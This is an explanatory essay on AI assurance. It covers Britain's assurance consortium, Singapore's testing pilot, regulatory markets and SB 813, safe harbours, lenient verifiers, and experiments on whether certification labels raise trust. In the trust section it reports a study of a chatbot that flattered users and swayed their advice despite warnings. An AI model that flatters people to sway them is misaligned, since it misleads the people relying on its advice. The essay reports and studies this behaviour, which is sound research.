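Journals and conferences prefer new findings, so an academic may get little credit for repeating last year's test on this year's model. Yet a repeated test showed how many errors remained in IBM's software, and repeated audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said the discrimination would stop.

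## What ways of working together have been proposed and tried?

Singapore has paired companies with outside testers and published what they learned. Britain has convened a consortium to build an assurance profession, but the consortium is still preparing its main products. The most ambitious idea, in which governments license private bodies to verify AI companies, still exists mostly in academic papers and draft laws. Nobody has yet shown that any of these arrangements makes AI systems safer.

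| Model | Who sets the goals | Who checks | Who pays | Who is liable for harm | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British consortium | Professional and standards bodies, with government backing | Any assurance provider | The provider's client | The company, as now | Nobody yet, though a voluntary register might strike people off |
| Singapore's pilot | The company and its tester together | A specialist testing firm | Participants gave staff time, and a public foundation ran the scheme | The company, as now | Nobody, because the pilot gave no approvals |
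| Regulatory market | Government | A licensed private regulator that the company chooses | The company | The company, unless the law changes this | The private regulator, and the government above it |
| California's SB 813, as first drafted | A private verifier, in a plan that the state accepts | The same verifier | Presumably the company | The company, but certification gives it a defence in court | The verifier, and the state attorney general above it |

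### Britain tries to build a profession

The British plan relies on persuasion. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised a consortium, a skills framework, a map of the information that assessors need and an £11 million innovation fund. The consortium began work in June 2026. According to BCS, which leads it, the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. The trade association techUK runs an Industry Advisory Group through which companies that build, buy and use AI give their views (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

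The consortium has five strands of work, each with an output due in the first year. Members are writing a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, and working out how people who follow the code could register. They are also mapping the information that each kind of assurance requires. In the last two strands, they will recommend how to align British standards with those of the EU and the United States, and how the profession should grow. In a notice for a September 2026 event, techUK said the code, the skills framework and the information map were under way.

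Several members have an interest in what the consortium produces. BCS might run a register, BSI sells certificates, and UKAS charges for accreditation. They also know more than almost anyone about running such schemes, so leaving them out would have been foolish. The consortium's lack of power over AI companies is a more serious problem. A developer that refuses to show an assessor its records today could still refuse after the consortium publishes its guidance, unless a customer or a law requires disclosure.

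Keir Starmer's government wrote this plan, and Andy Burnham's has so far kept it. Kanishka Narayan, who announced the consortium, remained AI minister after Burnham's reshuffle on 20 July and now sits in cabinet. On 24 September, the deputy president of BCS told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was leading the consortium (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

But the new government is spending far more on the security of advanced AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about eleven times the innovation fund. Some of the institute's work will be on technical standards, which could eventually help ordinary assurance firms too.

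Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want to connect the two efforts. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would certify the firms that meet them, and public bodies would have a list of firms to hire. This would bring assurance firms some customers, which a code of ethics does not. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could also lower costs for new firms, but if every firm used it in the same way, they might all miss the same faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the plan would take the institute beyond its present remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

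### Where the £11 million went

The roadmap promised that the innovation fund would open for applications in spring 2026, but in January the government made a direct award instead. NPL will receive £10.5 million before VAT to run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million.

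If the fund pays for the whole contract, that will use 95 per cent of the money and leave about £500,000 for everyone else. Assurance start-ups may still get some through the centre, which says it will offer funding opportunities. But in its September notice, months after the promised date, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

NPL is a sensible choice for at least part of the work because it is Britain's national authority on measurement, and AI testers often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. Suppose a tester asks the bank's chatbot 200 questions and finds four wrong answers, an error rate of 2 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of those customers ask, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8 to 5 per cent. If a rival chatbot gave eight wrong answers in the same test, its measured error rate would be twice as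 high, but the bank would not have good evidence that it was worse.

The centre is only starting to choose which testing problems to tackle first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes a call for evidence on this question, which closed on 9 October. The centre officially launched on 10 November. The agenda in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists a video address by Narayan and a speech by an official from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This is further evidence that the plan survived the change of prime minister.

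A smaller British scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave more than £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The scheme encouraged the teams to work with regulators, and the teams' methods have been public since it ended in March 2025. It would be useful to find out how many auditors have used them.

### Singapore pairs companies with testers

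Singapore started by testing actual products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's report, 17 deployers and 16 testers took part, from industries including healthcare and finance.

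The pairs tested finished applications instead of the models inside them. These applications summarised documents, answered questions from an organisation's own records, or worked as chatbots. Each pair had to decide which failures mattered, find or create test data, run the tests and interpret the results. The foundation drew four practical lessons from their experience.

The first was to choose tests that fit the application. A bank, for example, has to start from its own rules and the customers who could lose money.

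Participants also found that suitable test data rarely existed. A company might have thousands of real conversations but few that include an unusual or hostile request. Testers can ask a language model to write such requests, but someone who knows the business then has to check that they are realistic.

The third lesson was to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, as Resaro did with the legal research tool. The deployer has to cooperate with this kind of testing.

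Finally, testers often use one language model to mark another's answers, because people cannot read them all. The foundation recommended doing this cautiously and comparing the marks with human judgements. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers contain a false promise. A marking model that catches 90 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will flag 18 bad answers and 49 good ones. Only 27 per cent of the flagged answers would be bad, and a tester who reported all 67 as failures would overstate the number of failures more than threefold.

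These useful lessons come from real deployments, but the participants volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most companies to share information. The pilot had no comparison group of untested applications, so it could not show whether testing reduced harm. It also did not show whether companies would keep paying for tests once the organisers stopped finding them a partner.

In July 2025 the authority and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to AI agents and to risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. The sandbox is now more relevant to the bank's chatbot, which can refund fees as well as answer questions. It is still a way to develop tests, and companies that take part do not receive a licence or a certificate.

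### A market for private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a much larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. They thought governments lacked the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulated themselves would lack legitimacy. Their answer was to let private regulators compete under government supervision:

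1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods can achieve this result.
3. The law requires every company in the market to sign up with a licensed regulator, but the company chooses which one and pays for it.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises those that break the rules.
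5. Regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the required result, and clients can switch between them.
6. The government checks the results, and can suspend or cancel a regulator's licence.

In the bank's case, the government might require that no more than one customer in 10,000 gets a false answer about missed payments. One private regulator might ask the chatbot test questions every day, while another might read a sample of real conversations. The government could measure how many customers each regulator's clients had misled, and remove the licence of a regulator whose clients kept missing the target, without needing to know in advance which method was better.

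English legal services work a little like this. Under a 2007 law, the Legal Services Board oversees several regulators of lawyers, and some firms can choose between them. A firm that handles house sales, for example, may have a choice between the regulator for solicitors and the one for licensed conveyancers. This shows that a government can supervise regulators instead of every firm. But lawyers' work changes slowly compared with AI, and clients can complain to an ombudsman about a botched house sale.

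The model works less well when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose one private regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, while a lenient rival lets the risk reach 2 per cent. Over five years, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.99⁵), and the lenient one has a 90 per cent chance (0.98⁵). Counting catastrophes would not show the government which regulator was stricter, so it would have to judge their methods. That would take much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

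In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used game theory to model how private regulators would respond to different government rewards. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour was a poor incentive. AI companies would learn how hard the regulators were looking and adjust their behaviour, so the regulators would catch less and have less reason to improve their methods. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend that governments pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. The result comes from a mathematical model, but it suggests that a reward that sounds strict can backfire.

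### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Fathom, an American non-profit, has turned the idea into a bill that legislators can introduce. It calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Clark and Hadfield would require companies to sign up with a regulator, whereas Fathom's version makes verification voluntary and offers legal protection in return.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the best-known attempt. Its first version called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each organisation would have sent the state attorney general a plan for controlling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If approved, it could have certified AI models and applications for three years before reapplying. It would also have had to withdraw certificates from products that no longer met its requirements. The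 attorney general could have revoked the organisation's approval if its plan proved misleading or ineffective.

A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. This appealed to companies but alarmed people who thought victims should keep their right to sue.

California's legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025. The frontier AI law it did pass that year, SB 53, contains neither licensed verifiers nor a safe harbour for verified companies. Federal proposals for IVOs followed, but none has become law. Legislators therefore still have no working example to study as they choose between designs.

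### Should verified companies get protection from lawsuits?

The best argument for a safe harbour is that legal protection gives companies an incentive to buy assurance, which few do without one, even where politicians won't pass a compulsory audit law. Without a safe harbour, a jury may have to decide years later what a careful developer would have done. Knowing the standard beforehand gives companies a clearer target and may make it easier for small ones to get investment.

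However, if a verifier wrongly approves a product, a safe harbour still protects the company, and the injured person may get nothing. Fewer lawsuits could also mean less disclosure, since lawsuits can reveal internal documents that no auditor has published. And if a certificate blocks most claims, liability insurers have less to lose from a dangerous product, so they have less reason to inspect it.

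A safe harbour could make companies either safer or less safe. To illustrate the first case with an invented example, suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a £5 million loss, and meeting the verifier's standard would reduce this to 1.2 per cent. If the safe harbour persuades the developer to get verified, the expected yearly loss falls from £100,000 to £60,000.

A more careful developer has already met the standard and spends £30,000 a year on further precautions that reduce its risk from 1.2 to 0.4 per cent. While it is liable, this spending is worthwhile because it reduces expected claims by £40,000. Under a complete safe harbour, the precautions save it nothing, so it may drop them, which would raise the expected harm from £20,000 to £60,000.

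| Developer | Expected harm without a safe harbour | Expected harm with one |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | £100,000 | £60,000 |
| Careful | £20,000 | £60,000 |

If there are equal numbers of each, the gain and loss cancel out. A safe harbour therefore does most good where most companies are careless and the standard is high. It could do harm in an industry whose best companies are well ahead of the standard, which may happen when the technology changes faster than verifiers can update their tests.

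Legislators can also offer weaker protection. A certificate might create a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball proposes protecting certified developers only from liability for their customers' misuse of a model. A developer would have a defence if a criminal used its model for fraud, but not necessarily if its own agent attacked another company.

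Existing laws offer two other designs. Under Ohio's 2018 data protection law, a company that has followed a recognised security framework can use this as a defence when someone sues over a data breach. It has to show the court what it did, not just present a certificate. The EU's AI Act lets companies test AI in "regulatory sandboxes" under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable to anyone it harms.

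The European design is the more cautious starting point, because it gives companies a reason to cooperate with officials without leaving victims to bear the losses. It would probably attract fewer companies than SB 813, since lawsuits are one of the main things companies want to avoid. If legislators offer protection from lawsuits, they could require verified companies to carry insurance that pays victims regardless of fault. A company should lose the protection if it acts recklessly or makes false statements to the verifier.

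### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

A company that can choose its verifier may choose the one most likely to approve it. Supporters of IVOs reply that a government-licensed verifier that approves a bad product could lose its whole business, a much larger threat than losing one client. They also argue that competition may produce better tests, and that a single public verifier could be slow or out of date.

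Medical devices provide a close precedent, because European manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, which need government approval to operate. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip with the same dangerous design as one already recalled from the market. A Czech notified body was willing to approve the hip, so the government's approval of that body had not ensured that it was careful.

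The EU has since made it harder to become a notified body. This reduced the number of bodies and contributed to long waits, and the EU had to give manufacturers more time to comply. AI verification would probably involve the same trade-off between licensing verifiers strictly and having enough of them.

Even public regulators can compete this way. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched its main federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the companies it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency. A system that let Countrywide choose its supervisor was unlikely to stop its bad loans, although the switch didn't cause them.

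Governments could limit the danger by assigning verifiers to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment, or by making companies explain any change of verifier. Publishing how often each verifier refuses approval would help outsiders spot one that never does, though a verifier might rarely refuse because its clients are unusually good.

The threat to cancel a licence must also be credible. If three verifiers serve the market and one checks half the companies, cancelling its licence would immediately leave those companies without approval. Officials might keep a poor verifier in business to avoid this. A plan for moving clients to another verifier, or to a public tester for a few months, would make the threat more credible. Without such a plan, licensed verifiers could become harder to discipline than ordinary audit firms.

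### Forums and advisory groups

Other groups bring people together without licensing or testing anyone. Partnership on AI has published a series on AI assurance, including the papers on demand, trust in assurers and practical testing discussed earlier. The first in the series, *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, makes 12 recommendations to policymakers. These include funding places where industry, academics and civil society can work on shared problems, and using government purchasing and rules on data access to support assurance. The paper also recommends giving civil society groups and people from poorer countries the resources to help write international standards.

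Two of its recommendations help in comparing these approaches. The first is to work out which kinds of assessor are best at checking which qualities, and at which point in the supply chain. The second is to recognise that assurance matters most for whole systems and throughout their life. Singapore's pilot fits the second recommendation because it tested products in the settings where people use them. The American proposals on frontier AI concentrate on models rather than whole systems.

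Partnership on AI's members include technology companies, so it is encouraging that the group agrees with campaigners on the need for outside access. But it cannot make those companies grant that access. The best test of its papers is whether governments and buyers adopt the recommendations.

In 2026, Imperial College London, ICAEW, DSIT, the Office for Statistics Regulation and Validate AI organised a forum at Imperial to sketch a blueprint for practical AI assurance services. The services were to draw on lessons from older professions such as accountancy. According to Ralton, in *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance*, participants worked through uses of AI in healthcare, mental health services, taxation and insurance.

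Such exercises can expose disagreements before they become expensive to resolve. For example, an accountant may expect a formal opinion on a tax authority's chatbot, while a statistician wants to know how much its error rate varies between groups of taxpayers. Ralton's account describes design exercises rather than a finished plan, and the forum did not try its designs on real systems. Singapore's pairs were further ahead because they had to make such choices with real data and live products.

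### Do countries accept one another's assessments?

Some cross-border recognition exists, but most of it concerns the assessors. UKAS and accreditation bodies in many other countries review one another's work and agree to treat their accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in one country can therefore rely on a certificate from an accredited certifier in another, which saves a company from paying for the same audit twice. However, buyers don't have to accept the certificate as enough.

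Under the Common Criteria scheme for the security of IT products, about thirty countries recognise certificates that other members issue, normally only up to a limited level of assurance. Governments may insist on their own experts for more demanding tests. A similar arrangement for AI could cover routine tests first, but countries would have to agree on what those tests should be.

Agreement on standards doesn't guarantee legal recognition. The EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do a notified body's work only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The post-Brexit trade deal included no general agreement of this kind. A British company that needs outside approval for a face recognition system must therefore use an EU-recognised body, even if a British assessor could run the same tests.

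In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk" that shows which parts of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework correspond to NIST's risk management framework. Companies can use it to avoid preparing the same documents twice, but it does not oblige either government to accept tests carried out in the other country.

Governments are especially reluctant to rely on one another when they test the most powerful models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the developers or the American government could interrupt its work again.

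## Does assurance lead the public to trust AI, and should it?

In several experiments, people who learned that an AI system was certified said they trusted it more. There is less evidence that certificates change what people do, and these experiments don't show that certificates help anyone tell good systems from bad ones.

A bank customer may tell a pollster they trust the bank's chatbot but never use it, or may distrust it but use it every week because the phone queue is too long. Neither their stated trust nor their use shows whether the chatbot deserves trust. To learn whether trust depends on quality, researchers would have to check whether people rely more on accurate chatbots than on inaccurate ones.

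### What people say in surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). KPMG, which sells assurance, paid for part of the research, though the university team says it worked independently.

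People can evidently be wary of AI and still use it carelessly. Although 54 per cent of the respondents were wary of trusting AI, 66 per cent used it regularly and 72 per cent accepted its use. About two in three employees said they had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

Across eight safeguards in the same survey, an average of 83 per cent of respondents agreed, at least "somewhat", that they would be "more willing to trust an AI system" if the safeguard were in place. This is weak evidence that assurance produces trust. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, agreeing committed them to nothing, and few people would say that a safeguard would make them trust AI less. Most also know little about existing safeguards, since 83 per cent were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

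In a statistical model of the answers, the strongest predictor of trust was a combination of belief that current safeguards are adequate and confidence in the institutions that use AI. But a single survey can't show whether these views or the trust came first, since someone who already likes AI may assume that the rules are fine. Among people with high incomes, 69 per cent thought regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of those with low incomes.

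Some polls measure something broader than trust in AI systems. In a 2025 survey, only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to benefit their country over the next 20 years, a result that Partnership on AI presents as part of a "trust gap". A person could doubt that AI will benefit the country because they expect to lose their job to a very accurate machine, and an audit of its accuracy would not reassure them.

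### What happens when people see a label

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted various AI systems and how willing they were to use them. Participants were then shown a real certification label and rated the same systems again as if each had earned it. For serious uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness from 53 to 61. For minor uses such as recommending music, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. Average trust in certified systems for serious uses was still lower than in uncertified systems for minor uses.

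These effects are small to medium, and may be overestimates. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Participants had also just answered questions about the label, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to some people and not to others. In the largest of their three experiments, they recruited 846 people, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, trust in a fictional system's competence averaged 5.1 with a label and 4.3 without one. Intention to use it rose from 3.4 to 4.0, which is only the middle of the scale. In an earlier experiment with 232 mostly young volunteers, the same kind of label had raised trust by more than two points, so the size of the effect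 seems to depend heavily on who takes part.

The label also affected how people rated systems without one. People who had seen a certified system rated the competence of an uncertified one at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. The researchers stated explicitly that the uncertified system had no certificate, whereas real companies rarely advertise that they lack one. Even so, a small company that can't afford certification might lose customers to a certified rival whose product is no better.

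Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, got a very different result. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to hand to a financial adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no quality check, a second had one certified by the well-known testing organisation TÜV, a third had one mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

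| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Felt they understood it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance. The only real effect was in the last column, where people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who read about no check. The researchers didn't test what people understood, so that feeling may have been wrong.

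The wording may explain why this certificate failed where the British one worked. de Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told them that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". No experiment has compared the two wordings, but stating a certificate's limits could plausibly make it less persuasive.

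The adviser's returns affected the German participants' trust far more than certificates did. The researchers told half of them that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent, and the first group trusted it much more. The description had mentioned that market conditions affected the returns, so a lucky adviser could win more trust than a well-tested one.

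Stated trust can also change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery lowered moral trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations. Even the largest drop was small, meaning that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than one who didn't about 55 per cent of the time. The warnings did even less to stop people being swayed by the chatbot's advice.

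A certificate might even make people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes an academic experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and lowered their vigilance, but both effects diminished once they had used the system. That is reassuring for tools whose mistakes users can see, but rejected job applicants cannot learn this way because nobody tells them whether the hiring tool was wrong.

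Labels with several grades may be more useful than a simple pass. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer showed people imaginary products with different levels of data security and privacy, and trust rose with the level on the label. In another experiment, Pfeuffer used a traffic-light label, and better ratings also raised the price people put on smart fridges and voice assistants. Such a label could help buyers avoid a poor product as well as choose a good one, provided the grades are accurate.

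### Does it matter who issues the label?

The UK government's 2025 roadmap states that, for the public, the organisation providing assurance "is as important as the process". The roadmap doesn't name the research behind this claim, but *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. It found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, but that trust increased among people who trusted the issuing institution.

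This may explain an odd result in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Assurance by "an independent third party" was the least popular of the eight safeguards, though 74 per cent agreed that it would increase their trust. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, with 86 per cent. The third party was unnamed, and people may reasonably want to know who it is before they rely on it.

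When people do think about certifiers, they want them to be independent. In interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, people said auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify. Most auditors and certifiers in AI assurance would fail that standard, because the companies they examine pay them. The public might not notice this if the auditor or certifier is well known.

### Reading more into a certificate than it says

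Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit establishes and what the public thinks it establishes. For example, a clean audit means only that the auditor found no material misstatement in the accounts, but many people believe it rules out fraud.

Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants offered to online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers also expected better products from shops that displayed it. ICAEW's *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023) describes a discussion in which a senior figure from a software company warned that consumers were misreading AI assurance too.

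The Digital Trust Label, the certificate in the Swiss experiment, shows how this could happen. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Suppose the bank's chatbot earned the label.

| What the label covers (examples) | What a customer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Encryption of data as it travels | Nobody can trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules |
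| Responsibility for managing data properly | The bank keeps no record of the conversation |
| Steps to keep the service running | The chatbot's answers are correct |
| Equal treatment, with no price discrimination based on users' data | The bank's rules on debt are fair |
| A three-year award, with two audits in that time | Someone has tested the version in use today |

The third mistake is the most dangerous. "Reliability" sounds like a promise of accurate answers, so a customer might believe the chatbot when it wrongly says they can skip a payment.

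Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 people whether the label's definitions matched what they expected. Eleven said yes for security, nine for data protection, eight for reliability and only two for fair user interaction. Several wanted the label to include a measure of accuracy, and some worried that without one people would trust a labelled system blindly. In the larger survey, only 55 per cent thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet average trust rose.

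Changing the label would be a more practical remedy than educating the public, because few people will study a certification scheme before asking a chatbot a question. A label reading "Data security checked in March; accuracy not tested" would prevent more mistakes than one reading "Trustworthy AI". The word "trustworthy" can itself mislead. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports a study with 478 participants. Describing AI in cars as "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" didn't significantly change people's judgements of specific situations, but it made the technology seem more benevolent.

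Adding detail to a label can also raise trust without good reason. In one of the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, although the list gave no test results. Designers should therefore check what people believe after reading a label, as well as whether they like it.

### Should governments try to increase trust?

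Governments often treat public trust as a goal. The British roadmap's foreword says assurance has "a vital role to play in building confidence in AI systems", and the US government's NTIA suggests that better information can make it easier to build public trust in AI.

Critics of this goal think that governments should make AI more trustworthy and let people decide whether to trust it. Trust is easy to raise without improving anything. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, a certification label raised trust in AI systems that didn't exist and so had never been audited. A government that judged its policy by average trust would have little reason to prefer a demanding certificate to one that required no real checks.

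A hypothetical example shows how misleading that measure could be. Suppose a market has 50 good AI tools and 50 bad ones, and a typical person can't tell them apart and is willing to use half of each. A label raises willingness to use a tool from 50 to 60 per cent, but where some tools have labels, willingness to use unlabelled ones falls to 40 per cent.

| Policy | Good tools people would use | Bad tools people would use | Total |
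|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A label on every tool | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A label on good tools only | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The meaningless label increases the total by a fifth, while the accurate label leaves it unchanged. In a survey of average willingness, the accurate label would therefore look like a failure, although it is the only policy that steers people towards better tools.

The best reply is that unjustified mistrust also does harm, such as when a hospital rejects an accurate tool for reading scans. Even with the accurate label, people in the example refuse to use 20 good tools. Making those tools more accurate won't help people who never hear about the improvement, so someone has to communicate the evidence persuasively.

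This is a good argument for communicating evidence well, but not for treating more trust as success. Gillespie and colleagues call low trust "a significant challenge", yet their survey can't show how much of the public's wariness is mistaken. Governments could instead measure trust in good and bad systems separately and try to widen the gap. They would need independent evidence of which systems are good, so the measure would only be as reliable as the assurance used to judge them.

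### Giving affected people a say

Partnership on AI argues that affected communities, not just the organisations that buy and deploy AI, must be able to have justified trust in it, and that this will require sharing information about assurance and its results more widely. Many affected people don't choose the system. A job applicant, for example, can't choose which hiring tool an employer uses, so their willingness to use it matters less than their ability to influence or challenge it.

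Members of the public could help to choose the criteria. The Swiss foundation behind the Digital Trust Label based its criteria partly on a study of users, but experts wrote them, with help from service providers and auditors. A panel of bank customers, including some in debt, might have asked for a test of whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Before the phrase "fair user interaction" appeared on a label, they could also have pointed out that it was confusing. Panel members need to be paid and given technical support, or the companies that can afford to send staff will dominate the discussion.

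The public can take part in assurance without making every technical decision. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users preferred yearly checks while the experts wanted checks linked to updates. The experts' approach would be more likely to catch the bank's problem, which began with an update. Customers are better placed to say which mistakes would hurt them most, and testers can then work out how and when to look for those mistakes.

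People also need a way to challenge a result. Each label could link to a short report and a complaints form, so that a customer who received a false promise could report it to the certifier as well as the bank. The certifier would have to repeat the test, publish its answer and suspend the label if the fault was serious. Because the bank pays the certifier, the customer should be able to appeal to someone the bank doesn't pay, such as the accreditation body or a regulator.
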